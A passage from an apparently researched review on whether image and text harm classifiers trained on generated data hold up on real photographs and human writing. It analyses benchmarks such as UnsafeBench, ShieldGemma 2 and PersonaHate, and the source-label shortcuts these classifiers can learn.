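Classifiers trained on generated pictures may do worse on real ones because they learn useful features but a poor final decision. *Mind the Gap Between Synthetic and Real* (2024) trained different layers of a network on real or generated data and found that the drop in accuracy came mainly from the final layers. Geng and colleagues' aircraft results fit this explanation. With a new last layer trained on photographs, a model trained on 500,000 generated pictures did as well as one trained on 15,000 retrieved pictures. Without the new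 layer, the first model scored 28.9% and the second 39.5%. Retraining the last layer on balanced data had a similar effect on Waterbirds, so retraining that layer may also partly repair a harm classifier trained on generated pictures.

### A trace can be obvious and do little harm

Networks can tell generated pictures from photographs almost perfectly, so a classifier trained on generated pictures could fail badly on photographs, but it doesn't have to. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, 2026) uses a standard inequality, under which a classifier's error rates on real and generated images can differ by at most d, the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If a detector separates equal numbers of real and generated images with accuracy a, then d is at least 2a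 − 1. At the 99.95% accuracy that You and colleagues reached, d is at least 0.999, so the inequality permits almost any loss of accuracy on real images.

In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) deliberately constructed the worst case. They used four recent generators, including FLUX.2 and HunyuanImage 3.0, to recreate photographs of big cats and bears from detailed captions, so the content matched closely. A network still separated real from generated pictures almost perfectly. They then trained a classifier on generated pictures with correct labels and real ones with reversed labels. In the most extreme case, its error rate was 0.5% on generated pictures and 99.25% on photographs, a failure that no test on generated pictures could have revealed.

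Ordinary training did not produce anything like this. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 network designs on generated pictures alone, and the designs that made fewer errors on generated pictures also made fewer on photographs. When Qwen-Image generated the pictures, the error on them accounted for 92% of the variation in the error on photographs. A developer can therefore use generated test pictures to compare network designs, as long as the generator stays the same. Adamkiewicz and colleagues' results show that comparing generators this way would be a mistake. Measuring the error rate on photographs still requires testing on photographs.

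Generated pictures can be useful even when they are detectable, but how far they differ from real ones still matters. Kua and Song trained four kinds of generator only on the images available to the classifier, then added the output to those images. On five of six datasets, generators whose output their classifiers could more easily tell from real data tended to help less. Cropping, rotating and otherwise altering the real images could also achieve most of the largest gains without a generator.

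Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, compared two generators on CIFAR-10's classes. Classifiers trained on pictures from EDM, a diffusion model the researchers had fitted to this task, recognised real pictures almost as well as classifiers trained on real ones. Classifiers trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 did much worse, particularly on frogs, birds and cats. In those classes, the generated pictures were also far from the real ones as measured by a separate network's features. A developer could measure this distance for each category of harm before training anything, using only a small set of real images.

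### Why fine-grained classes suffer most, and which harms resemble them

A task is fine-grained when its classes differ only in a few details. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but Geng and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion often drew the wrong number of engines or arranged the wheels incorrectly. The pictures are still recognisable as planes, but they lack the correct details a classifier needs to learn aircraft types. Traces make this worse because they change the same small details. A network can still recognise a cat when one clue is missing, because it can also use the others, such as ears, fur, whiskers and a familiar outline.

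Real examples and tighter control over the generator can recover part of the loss. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) guided the generator with outlines taken from 3D models of the objects. This raised the detection score from 70.9 to 76.0 when the training set also included eight real samples. *Beyond Objects* (2025) adapted a generator to fine-grained classes and paid more attention to the context around each object. On bird species, five photographs per class plus generated pictures gave 75.8% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for ten photographs per class alone.

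None of these experiments used harm categories, so applying their results to harm classifiers is an inference. The harm categories most like aircraft types are probably specific symbols and weapon parts. An extremist emblem may differ from a harmless one by a few strokes, and a part that makes a rifle fire automatically may look like ordinary hardware. If the generator gets the strokes or the shape slightly wrong, the classifier learns to recognise an object that doesn't exist. For these categories, I expect both generator traces and wrong details to hurt accuracy considerably, and a few dozen real examples to help a great deal.

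Gore and nudity are more like ImageNet's broad classes. Blood, skin and body shape usually fill much of the picture, so the generator's traces alone should reduce accuracy only slightly. But accuracy on broad classes still fell a lot when the generated pictures lacked variety. A classifier trained on well-lit, centred wounds could miss a dark, blurred photograph of a car crash. Policies also make distinctions within these categories, such as allowing surgery but banning torture, and those decisions may again depend on small details.

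The closest evidence on gore comes from medicine. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) tested generated pictures on five trauma classification tasks, using a small head on a frozen network, a setup similar to that of many harm classifiers. The classifiers had higher recall on generated pictures than on matched real ones, and the generated classes were easier to separate in the network's features.

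## Do image harm classifiers fail when the source of the images changes?

Some image harm classifiers do worse on images from an unfamiliar source, but published tests do not show that generator traces are the reason. None of the harm classifier studies described here separates generator traces from style and content, which the aircraft experiment did by adding traces to real photographs. Most of them compare scores on two collections that also differ in subject matter, labelling policy and how many of the images are harmful.

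### UnsafeBench: the same search terms, two sources

Qu and colleagues built UnsafeBench to compare classifiers on real and generated images of the same kinds of harm. It uses the 11 categories in OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E, which range from sexual, violent and hateful images to deception and spam. With help from a language model, they turned the policy's definitions into 158 search terms, then used the same terms to find both sets of images. The real images came from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned web images, and the generated ones from Lexica, a public gallery of pictures that users generated, mostly with Stable Diffusion.

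Two of the researchers labelled each of the 12,932 images they found, and a third broke ties. They excluded images they could not judge, such as those that were blurred or had illegible text, which left 10,146 images, about half from each source. The excluded images made up 29% of the generated images but only 13% of the real ones, so the benchmark leaves out many of the generator's failures.

The researchers then ran eight classifiers, each on the categories it covers. Seven cover sexual images. The last row of the table gives the score of a filter that flags every image, calculated from the numbers of harmful and harmless images.

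| Classifier | Images its developers trained it on to detect harm | F1, real | F1, generated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded | 800 generated | 0.692 | 0.815 | +0.123 |
| NSFW_Detector | real, from LAION | 0.783 | 0.678 | −0.105 |
| NudeNet | real | 0.650 | 0.596 | −0.054 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | none | 0.833 | 0.727 | −0.106 |
| LLaVA | none | 0.674 | 0.866 | +0.192 |
| InstructBLIP | none | 0.796 | 0.757 | −0.039 |
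| GPT-4V | unknown | 0.866 | 0.827 | −0.039 |
| Flagging everything | – | 0.82 | 0.76 | −0.06 |

The first two rows are the most interesting pair because both classifiers put a small head on CLIP's features. Each does better on the kind of image it was trained on, which is generated images for MultiHeaded and real ones for NSFW_Detector. We would expect this if each had learned the source of its training images, and Qu and colleagues call the mismatch between training and test images a key factor.

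The other rows make that explanation doubtful. LLaVA, a general vision-language model, gains even more than MultiHeaded on generated images, although its developers did not train it on a set of generated harmful images. Stable Diffusion's filter loses almost exactly as much as NSFW_Detector, although it uses a list of sensitive concepts instead of a trained head.

The changes for MultiHeaded and NSFW_Detector differ by 0.228, and those for LLaVA and InstructBLIP differ by 0.231. LLaVA and InstructBLIP are general models that share some training data, and neither was trained specifically to detect harm. A difference of this size can therefore arise without any difference in the source of the harmful training images.

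MultiHeaded and NSFW_Detector also differ in more than the source of their training images. MultiHeaded has linear heads, while NSFW_Detector's head is a small multilayer network. NSFW_Detector's training images came from an earlier LAION collection, so they resemble the benchmark's real half, which also comes from LAION, in more ways than being real. The benchmark's sexual category is broad, covering suggestive poses, sex toys and cartoon nudity, whereas MultiHeaded's developers trained it to find sexually explicit images. If suggestive but clothed photographs are common in the LAION half, MultiHeaded would miss them because its definition of sexual content is narrower.

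MultiHeaded's F1 may also be lower on real images only because its threshold needs adjusting. AUROC would settle this because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but Qu and colleagues report only F1.

Another of their tests suggests that generated images are harder to classify in some respects, whatever a classifier was trained on. They took images that each classifier had classified correctly and altered them very slightly, once with random noise and three times with changes calculated to reverse the classification. On average, MultiHeaded still classified 51% of the altered real images correctly, but only 41% of the altered generated ones. If training on generated images had made MultiHeaded more confident in classifying them, it should have done better on the altered generated images than on the altered real ones.

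### How many of the images are harmful?

F1 depends on the share of harmful images, which differs between the two halves of UnsafeBench. The effect is clearest with Q16, which was trained only on real images.

| Category | Harmful share, real | Harmful share, generated | Q16's F1, real | Q16's F1, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shocking | 27% | 72% | 0.630 | 0.836 |
| Health | 21% | 53% | 0.144 | 0.615 |
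| Political | 41% | 76% | 0.271 | 0.597 |
| Deception | 50% | 18% | 0.762 | 0.384 |
| Hate | 22% | 10% | 0.641 | 0.336 |
| Violence | 39% | 45% | 0.693 | 0.612 |

In eight of the nine categories Q16 covers, all except violence, its F1 moved in the same direction as the share of harmful images. Someone who saw only the health and political scores might conclude that Q16 had learned to recognise generated images, but the deception and hate scores point to the opposite conclusion.

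The same correction removes one of MultiHeaded's apparent gains. Its F1 on shocking images rises from 0.644 for real images to 0.780 for generated ones. But a classifier that caught 70% of the harmful images and wrongly flagged 17% of the harmless ones in both halves would score about 0.65 and 0.79. So these scores are no evidence that the source matters.

For sexual images the correction is small, because 69% of the real images and 61% of the generated ones are harmful. A classifier with 70% recall and a 20% false alarm rate on both sources would score 0.78 on the real images and 0.77 on the generated ones. That small difference explains little of NSFW_Detector's drop and none of MultiHeaded's gain.

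MultiHeaded is also worse at detecting violence in photographs than in generated images. Its F1 on violence is 0.247 for real images and 0.533 for generated ones. If it wrongly flags 10% of the harmless images in each half, its recall would be about 16% on real violence and 41% on generated violence. Even in the most extreme case, where it flags every harmless photograph and no harmless generated image, its recall would be slightly lower on the photographs.

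So MultiHeaded misses more violence in photographs than in generated images, as it would if it had learned the generator. But LLaVA also does worse on photographs, with a recall of about 30% on real violence and 52% on generated violence by the same calculation. Perhaps violence on Lexica is more blatant, since people who type a violent prompt usually want the violence to be the subject of the picture, whereas a web photograph may show it at the edge of a crowd.

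### Paintings and grids

Qu and colleagues directly tested two visible differences, the painterly style and the grid layout common in generated images. They took 20 sexual and 20 violent images from LAION-5B, all realistic and recognised by the relevant classifiers. They used Stable Diffusion to turn each image into an oil painting at six strengths, and rearranged each one into grids of 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 smaller images. After manually checking for edits that had changed the content, they kept 17 originals and their 153 variants.

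NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16, all trained on real images, generally classified fewer variants correctly as the painting effect grew stronger and the grids grew finer.

The grids are the cleaner test because making them adds no generator traces. Layout alone can therefore cause a classifier to miss harm. This may be partly because each picture becomes too small. If a classifier shrinks its input to 224 pixels across, each picture in a 4 × 4 grid is only 56 pixels wide, and a wound or a weapon may no longer be visible.

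The paintings are harder to interpret because Stable Diffusion adds its own traces along with the brushstrokes. An edited image passes through the decoder at every strength, even when the picture barely changes, so if the decoder's pattern were causing the errors, most of them should have appeared at the weakest setting. The gradual decline suggests that the visible style matters more, although denoising also alters the image more at higher strengths and so may leave more traces. Editing the same photographs at the same strengths with a prompt for an ordinary photograph would have separated the effect of style from the effect of denoising.

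Seventeen originals is also a small sample, and the researchers chose images that the classifiers had already got right, so any change could only lower the score. The experiment tested how classifiers trained on photographs handle an unfamiliar style. The developer of a classifier like MultiHeaded needs to know how well a classifier trained on generated images handles photographs, which the experiment did not test.

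### Classifiers trained on both sources

Qu and colleagues responded to these results by training classifiers on both real and generated images from UnsafeBench. PerspectiveVision, the main one, is a version of LLaVA fine-tuned on 80% of the benchmark. They also trained two simpler classifiers on CLIP's features, one with a small new head for each category and one with learned text prompts like Q16's. They tested all of these classifiers and GPT-4V on images from other collections.

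| Classifier | UnsafeBench (held-out part) | SMID (real) | MultiHeaded's training set (generated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New heads on CLIP | 0.859 | 0.365 | 0.654 |
| Learned prompts on CLIP | 0.687 | 0.623 | 0.500 |
| PerspectiveVision | 0.844 | 0.557 | 0.675 |
| GPT-4V, without fine-tuning | 0.717 | 0.532 | 0.577 |

Three other collections, of pornography, self-harm and violent behaviour, seem to contain only harmful images. A filter that flagged everything would get a perfect F1 on them, so PerspectiveVision's scores of 0.91 to 0.99 are little evidence that it can tell harmful images from harmless ones.

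The new heads on CLIP did best on UnsafeBench and worst on SMID, even though both sources were in their training data. A change from generated to real images can't explain that drop, but SMID's labels probably explain some of it. SMID contains 2,941 photographs rated by how morally good or bad they are, and the "bad" ones illustrate ideas such as inequality and degradation as well as physical harm. A classifier that follows a content policy would not flag a photograph for illustrating inequality.

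Qu and colleagues credit PerspectiveVision's lead on MultiHeaded's pictures to the many generated images in its training data. The learned prompts were trained on the same images and scored only 0.500, so the data cannot fully explain the lead. MultiHeaded's pictures come from text-to-image models that include Stable Diffusion, the main generator behind Lexica, so this comparison did not test performance on an unfamiliar generator.

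PerspectiveVision's training data is fairly well balanced overall, with 44% of the generated images and 36% of the real ones harmful. It is much less balanced within categories. In the shocking category, generated images make up 77% of the harmful images but only 32% of the harmless ones. In the deception category, they make up 24% of the harmful images and 60% of the harmless ones. A classifier trained on this data could learn to treat traces of a generator as a sign of harm in gruesome pictures and of harmlessness in pictures of conspiracy theories. Qu and colleagues did not check whether PerspectiveVision does this.

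In *T2ISafety*, Li, Shi and colleagues trained another classifier, ImageGuard, on a mixture of real and generated images. They found few real images of some kinds of harm in LAION, so they added images from several diffusion models, and ten people labelled the results. The whole collection has 68,000 images, including a part on fairness. Fine-tuning a general vision-language model on this data raised its F1 on their own test set from 0.551 to 0.840, and changes to the network's design added only another 0.02. They also compared ImageGuard with other classifiers on MultiHeaded's generated pictures and SMID's photographs.

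| Classifier | F1, MultiHeaded's pictures (generated) | F1, SMID (real) |
|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded | 0.942 | 0.175 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 0.358 | 0.263 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.530 | 0.666 |
| GPT-4o | 0.625 | 0.521 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.489 | 0.644 |
| ImageGuard | 0.689 | 0.704 |

MultiHeaded's drop from 0.942 to 0.175 does not by itself show that the classifier learned the generator. The first score is on the images its developers trained it on, so it partly measures memorization. The second is on SMID, whose labels extend well beyond the five kinds of harm MultiHeaded is designed to detect. Stable Diffusion's filter, which mainly targets sexual content, also does very badly on SMID. On UnsafeBench, whose labels are closer to MultiHeaded's own policy, MultiHeaded's F1 was 0.500.

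ImageGuard did about equally well on both collections after training on a mixture of images that included generated ones. So a classifier can be trained partly on generated images without failing on photographs. Li and colleagues did not train a version on generated images alone, so their results don't show how much the real images helped.

### ShieldGemma 2: a large drop that proves little

*ShieldGemma 2* describes a 4-billion-parameter classifier that Google fine-tuned from its general model Gemma 3 to detect sexually explicit, dangerous and violent images. Google used its image generator Imagen to produce about 10,000 training images for each of these three categories. The prompts combined topics, places and visual styles, such as a pointillist painting of a gunman in a Marrakech market. Varying the style should make it harder for the classifier to rely on one particular look instead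 of the harmful content.

The team then added 120,000 real images from WebLI, Google's collection of about 10 billion captioned web images. They picked these at random from images whose captions a text classifier had given more than a 10% chance of breaking a policy. They also added more generated images, made from prompts that an earlier text classifier had misjudged. Gemini 2 Flash labelled the training images, using the written policies and a few worked examples.

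Real images are therefore the majority, but an image's source could still predict its label. Many web pictures with a slightly suspicious caption will be harmless, while the Imagen prompts were meant to test the limits of the policies. Google's description of the training data doesn't give the percentage of images from each source that are harmful, so the strength of the correlation between source and label is unknown.

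Google tested the model on about 500 new generated images per policy and on 603 images from UnsafeBench, both real and generated, which the team relabelled under its own policies. These are the F1 scores for sexual content, as percentages:

| Classifier | Google's generated benchmark | Relabelled UnsafeBench | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 88.6 | 64.2 | 24.4 |
| Gemma 3, without fine-tuning | 82.5 | 50.4 | 32.1 |
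| GPT-4o mini | 80.3 | 57.1 | 23.2 |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 80.0 | 42.1 | 37.9 |

ShieldGemma 2 scored 24 points lower on UnsafeBench than on the generated benchmark, but Gemma 3, which did not have the same fine-tuning, dropped 32 points. ShieldGemma 2's lead over Gemma 3 therefore grew from 6 points to 14. If fine-tuning had mainly taught ShieldGemma 2 to recognise Imagen's traces, its lead should have shrunk on images without them.

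The drop may come from a lower share of harmful images rather than any loss of ability. On Google's benchmark, 39% of the images in the sexual category are harmful. ShieldGemma 2 catches 89.7% of them with a precision of 87.6%, which implies it wrongly flags about 8% of the harmless ones. Google's policy is narrower than UnsafeBench's, and relabelling sharply reduced the number of images counted as harmful. If only about 8% of the relabelled images were harmful, the same recall and false alarm rate would give an F1 of 64. Google doesn't report the actual share.

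For dangerous and violent images, relabelling left so few harmful examples that the team instead reported false alarm rates, which don't depend on how common harm is. ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged about 11% of harmless images as dangerous, compared with roughly 9% implied by its scores on the generated benchmark. For violence, the rate was about 4%, compared with about 10% on the generated benchmark. Neither result suggests that the classifier fails when the source of the images changes. However, Google combined UnsafeBench's real and generated images into one score, which could hide a weakness on photographs.

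### A training set where the generator gives away the label

The dataset in *Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web* (Muneer and Woo, 2025) gives a classifier the clearest opportunity to learn the source of an image instead of the harm. The data is for a filter that checks both an image and its prompt, and it has a million such pairs, half of them harmful. Every harmful image comes from one of two fast versions of Stable Diffusion XL, Lightning and Turbo, and 20,000 of the pairs contain changes designed to fool a filter. The harmless half contains 400,000 images from DiffusionDB, a public gallery of generated pictures, and 100,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

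A filter could label this set by recognising images from Lightning and Turbo. Recognising generated images in general would not be enough, because most of the harmless images are generated too. The filter could also use differences in the text, since a language model, Mistral 7B, wrote the prompts for the Lightning images, while the harmless prompts and captions come from the two existing collections. The filter uses CLIP to process the image and text in each pair, and the evidence on frozen features suggests that CLIP preserves at least some information about the source.

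Muneer and Woo trained on 70% of the pairs and validated on the other 30%, which came from the same sources. Their main test used prompts written by people. The filter reached 92.3% accuracy and an F1 of 88.0%, compared with 80.0% for a fine-tuned Q16. That is some evidence that it does more than recognise Mistral's wording. The evidence is weaker for images, because Muneer and Woo do not name the generator that made the test images. If one generator made both the harmful and the harmless images, its traces could not have helped the filter tell them apart, and the score would be good evidence that the filter had learned to recognise the harm. If the harmless images came from somewhere else, the filter could again have used the source to separate them.

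They report no results on harmful photographs. They acknowledge that the harmless examples should match the harmful ones more closely in context, which would help with topic shortcuts. They would also need harmless pictures from Lightning and Turbo to remove the source shortcut. Those pictures would also allow a test that varies harm and source independently.

### Newer generators

Leng and colleagues come closest to testing a harm classifier on held-out generators. They wanted to measure how often the seven generators from their detector tests produce unsafe images. To find a reliable way to label the images, they had two people label 400 of them and compared three automatic classifiers with those labels. OpenAI's Moderation API matched the human labels on 89.2% of the images, MultiHeaded on 73.5% and Stable Diffusion's filter on 59.0%.

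MultiHeaded's training pictures are older than any of the seven generators. Its 73.5% agreement is poor for a filter, but there is no matching figure for the generators it was trained on, so it is impossible to say how far its agreement fell. The researchers also did not break the result down by generator or separate missed harm from false alarms.

Other figures in the same study hint at the type of error. If MultiHeaded relied on traces of its original generators, it should treat unfamiliar images as safe, as the deepfake detectors did. Leng and colleagues gave each generator 30 detailed unsafe prompts, made ten images per prompt, and published the share that MultiHeaded flagged. For four of the generators, they also published the share that the Moderation API flagged.

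| Generator | Flagged by MultiHeaded | Flagged by the Moderation API |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 38.3% | 28.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 33.7% | 20.0% |
| TokenFlow | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Janus Pro | 65.7% | 61.3% |

MultiHeaded flagged more images than the more accurate classifier in all four cases. For two other generators, Janus and VILA-U, it flagged 31.3% and 44.3% of images, fewer than the Moderation API, which flagged at least 37.3% and 46.0% in a separate test. So MultiHeaded does not automatically treat unfamiliar images as safe. These figures are only totals, though, and a classifier could flag the right number of images but choose the wrong ones.

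In a larger 2026 study, Giakoumoglou and colleagues found a more consistent problem with missed harm. They turned news captions into unsafe prompts, ran them through five open generators and had people judge 1,500 of the pictures. The pictures that automatic moderation tools flagged were usually harmful (high precision), but the tools missed many harmful ones (low recall). They were particularly bad at catching harmful stereotypes and hate. This suggests gaps in what the tools cover, but the study had no matching set of photographs, so it can't show whether the tools would have caught more of the same harm in real images.

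### When the category matters more than the source

A classifier's miss rate can depend far more on the kind of harm than on the image's source. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, tested classifiers on generated images in 14 categories, after checking by hand that the images showed the intended content. The table gives the share of harmful images that two of the classifiers caught.

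| Classifier | Explicit pornography | Weapons and conflict | Blood | Drug crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW detector | 97.8% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| Q16 | 10.5% | 79.2% | 88.5% | 83.3% |

All of these images are generated, so the difference between 98% and 2% cannot come from switching from real to generated images. The NSFW detector detects only sexual content. Q16, which was trained on photographs and does not cover sexual content, still caught 88.5% of the generated images of blood. A developer who tested only the NSFW detector, and only on generated violence, could easily blame the generator for failures that occur because the detector does not cover violence.

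The wording of the policy can matter just as much. Zhang and colleagues asked a small vision-language model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, to find images of illegal trade. It caught 2.4% of them when given a general definition and 86.0% when given a description of what to look for in each case, such as cash changing hands inside a newspaper. The second figure makes the model look better than it is, because the description came from people's notes on what the harmful images showed, and the test had no harmless images with which to measure false alarms. But the images were the same both times, so the model missed most of them with the general definition because of the instruction, not because of how the images were made.

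Automatic judges do not agree much about harm in real photographs either. *No Safe Dose* reports that its four judges agree much more closely on real images than on generated ones, since all four passed 93.9% of 1.5 million web photographs, but most of that agreement is about ordinary harmless pictures. At least one judge flagged 91,466 photographs, yet the four judges raised only about 98,600 flags in total. More than nine in ten of the flagged photographs must therefore have had only one flag.

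## Do text harm classifiers trained on generated text work on human writing and new models?

Classifiers trained entirely on generated text can recognise human-written hate speech about as well as some classifiers trained on human text. They do better on generated text, even from generators not used to make their training data, but much of the gap comes from the human-written tests being harder. There is less evidence about new models, partly because the newest ones in these studies produced no hate speech to test with. Most of the research is on hate speech, so the findings may not apply to requests for dangerous instructions or other kinds of harm.

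### Adding generated text to human text

In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2021) started with five human-labelled collections of texts, mostly tweets. For each collection, they fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, an early language model, on the hateful texts and another on the harmless ones. They used the two copies to generate up to 240,000 new texts, half of them hateful, and added these to the human-written training data.

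They tested three classifiers on human-written text. When the training and test texts came from the same collection, adding all 240,000 generated texts to the training data raised F1 by an average of 3% to 13%, depending on the classifier. When the classifiers trained on four collections and were tested on the fifth, F1 rose by 7% to 32%. Most of the gain came from higher recall. They credit a wider vocabulary, because the generated texts contained many hateful words that were rare or missing in the originals.

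The classifiers could have learned to separate the classes by how the texts were produced rather than by whether they were hateful. A different copy of GPT-2 generated each class, and the researchers filtered only the hateful texts, discarding about two thirds of them. Sun and colleagues found that copies of one model fine-tuned on different text can be easy to tell apart. But relying on these differences would not have helped the classifiers on human-written tests, so the improvement must have come from something else.

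Generated text can also help in languages with little labelled data. *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation* (Khullar, Nkemelu and colleagues, 2023) tests three ways to make Hindi and Vietnamese training data from hateful English posts: machine translation, translation that also replaces the targets with people and groups attacked in the new setting, and new posts written by BLOOM, an open multilingual model. Classifiers trained on the synthetic data did about as well as those trained on the available real posts, and sometimes better. However, real posts were scarce, so the classifiers trained on them were easy to match. The translated posts also keep much of what a person originally wrote, which makes them a weaker test of generated text than BLOOM's posts.

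### Training on generated text alone

Zhang and colleagues used no human-written hate speech as training text for PersonaHate. They collected 2,285 descriptions of imaginary speakers, more than half of which GPT-4o had inferred from posts on a 4chan board known for extremism. Eight language models then wrote short monologues giving each speaker's positive or negative views on 34 identity groups, which produced 791,283 usable texts. Six automatic judges voted on whether each text was hateful, and the 13.9% with at least four yes votes were labeled hateful. The final training set has 67,452 texts, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts for each identity group.

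The labels are reasonably good, agreeing with the majority of three human annotators on 87% of a sample. The texts also look fairly natural, since annotators asked whether a text was generated or human-written were right only 59% of the time. A classifier may still detect the difference easily, as classifiers often do with images that people can't tell apart.

The researchers tested their classifiers on three collections of human-written social media posts (HateXplain, Davidson and Measuring Hate Speech) and one generated collection, HateBenchSet. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) built HateBenchSet for *HATEBENCH* by having six language models write about the same 34 identity groups and labelling the 7,838 usable texts by hand. None of those six models wrote any of PersonaHate's training data, so HateBenchSet tests the classifiers on text from generators they weren't trained on, although most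 of the six are older models.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the average over all four benchmarks, which hides the difference between human and generated text. The table separates them.

| Classifier | Training text | Mean F1, three human-written benchmarks | F1, generated benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | human | 0.696 | 0.754 |
| BERT | PersonaHate | 0.689 | 0.869 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | human | 0.738 | 0.794 |
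| RoBERTa | PersonaHate | 0.704 | 0.871 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | human | 0.771 | 0.827 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | PersonaHate | 0.737 | 0.889 |

BERT trained on PersonaHate does almost as well on human writing as Detoxify, a BERT model trained on human comments, and much better on generated text. This comparison slightly favours PersonaHate because Detoxify was trained to detect toxic comments in general. PersonaHate's RoBERTa scores 0.03 to 0.07 lower on human writing than RoBERTa detectors trained specifically on hate speech. One of those detectors, Cardiff-RoBERTa, may have an unfair advantage because its 13 training datasets could include some of the benchmarks.

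Zhang and colleagues conclude that their data teaches general patterns of hate speech "rather than only model-specific artifacts". The scores support this, because a classifier that had learned only artifacts would do little better than chance on human posts. But a classifier can learn both, and a second experiment suggests that something like this happened. In that experiment, the researchers further trained four detectors on PersonaHate after they had already been trained on human text.

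| Detector | Change in mean F1, human-written benchmarks | Change in F1, generated benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | +0.020 | +0.114 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | +0.007 | +0.090 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 0.000 | +0.084 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | −0.008 | +0.044 |

Almost all of the improvement was on generated text. Cardiff-RoBERTa's average over the four benchmarks rose slightly, which Zhang and colleagues count as a significant gain, but its F1 on Davidson's human-written tweets fell from 0.908 to 0.846.

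The detectors more likely learned something about how language models express hatred than benefited from the identity groups that PersonaHate and HateBenchSet share. Measuring Hate Speech covers nearly the same groups, yet the four detectors improved on it by an average of only about 0.005. They could have learned a visible style, such as complete sentences and explicit insults, or traces that several models share. Either would help on a platform full of generated hate speech, but not much with human posts.

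By contrast, training on PersonaHate raised F1 by about 0.08 on both human and generated text for Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model not specialised for hate speech. So generated examples can teach a model much of the task, but they seem to do little to improve detection on human writing once a detector has learned from human examples.

### More generators help with human writing

To find out whether variety matters, Zhang and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3 on smaller sets, written by either one generator or all eight.

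| Training texts | Identity groups | Generators | Mean F1, human-written benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.581 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 8 | 0.659 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 0.673 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 8 | 0.723 |
| 51,000 | 34 | 1 | 0.726 |
| 67,000 | 34 | 8 | 0.736 |

With 10,000 texts, using eight generators instead of one raised F1 by 0.05 on human writing but made almost no difference on the generated text in HateBenchSet, where F1 was about 0.88 either way. A developer who tested only on generated text would therefore have seen little reason to add more generators.

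These gains probably come from better coverage of what people write. The texts in a single-generator set all have the same source, so adding other generators can't help by removing a difference in source. Most of the benefit disappears in the largest sets, which cover all 34 groups. The number of generators may explain even less than the remaining 0.01, because the last row also has about 16,000 more texts than the row above it.

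Generated text can also quickly provide training examples for topics that existing datasets lack. The researchers produced 540 labelled texts about newer targets of hatred, including people involved in disputes over masks and vaccines, and fine-tuned three models on them. On a benchmark covering these topics, Llama-3.1-8B's F1 rose from 0.610 to 0.767. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not fine-tuned, detected only 3% of the hateful posts about masks.

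### When the author predicts the label

PersonaHate is a real case like the earlier example of two generators with different refusal rates. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model trained on HateBenchSet might learn "generator-specific artifacts", but a model trained on their own data could do the same.

| Generators | Usable texts | Share labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 109,586 | 3.6% |
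| Claude 3 Haiku | 19,130 | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31,223 | 3.9% |
| Five open models | 631,344 | 15.1% to 18.7% |

Multiplying these counts by the hateful shares shows that the three commercial models generated about 5.5% of the hateful texts and 22.6% of the harmless ones. If a developer draws equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts without regard to the generator, the probability that a text is hateful is 5.5/(5.5 + 22.6), or about 0.2, if it came from a commercial model and about 0.55 if it came from an open one.

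This is calculated from the published counts. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the final 67,452 texts came from each generator, but they describe balancing the set by identity group and label, which would leave the correlation roughly unchanged.

A classifier that used only whether a text came from a commercial or an open model would label about 59% of texts correctly, so the shortcut is weak overall. It matters more for hateful text in a commercial model's style. In the terms of the earlier worked example, that style has a weight of about 1.4 towards "harmless", which is enough to lower recall from 90% to 77% when the evidence of harm is graded.

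The classifier could probably detect the difference in style. The researchers removed quotation marks, stage directions and other formatting, but this leaves most of a model's wording habits intact. When they plotted the eight models' texts about Muslims by meaning and style, those from commercial and open models fell in visibly different regions. The study does not break down the trained classifiers' errors by generator, so we don't know whether they use this difference.

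Labeling errors may also explain part of the difference in hateful shares. The three commercial models judged the text as well as generating it, and they may have labeled too little of their own writing as hateful.

The developer could easily balance the labels within each generator, because every generator wrote far more harmless texts than hateful ones. They could keep all 109,788 hateful texts and match each with a harmless text by the same model about the same group. But this would not add any hateful texts from the commercial models. Claude wrote only about 800, so the classifier would still train on few examples of hatred in Claude's style.

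### New models that write only harmless text

The correlation gets stronger as models become better at refusing. In HateBenchSet, 72% of GPT-3.5's usable texts are hateful, compared with 31% of GPT-4's and 27% of those from OPT, an older open model. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the data collection with the same six models and added three newer ones. These are the counts for five of the nine:

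| Generator | Hateful texts | Harmless texts | Refusals and other unusable texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 455 | 338 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 699 | 1,137 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 315 | 1,521 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | 316 | 1,520 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 1,253 | 577 | 6 |

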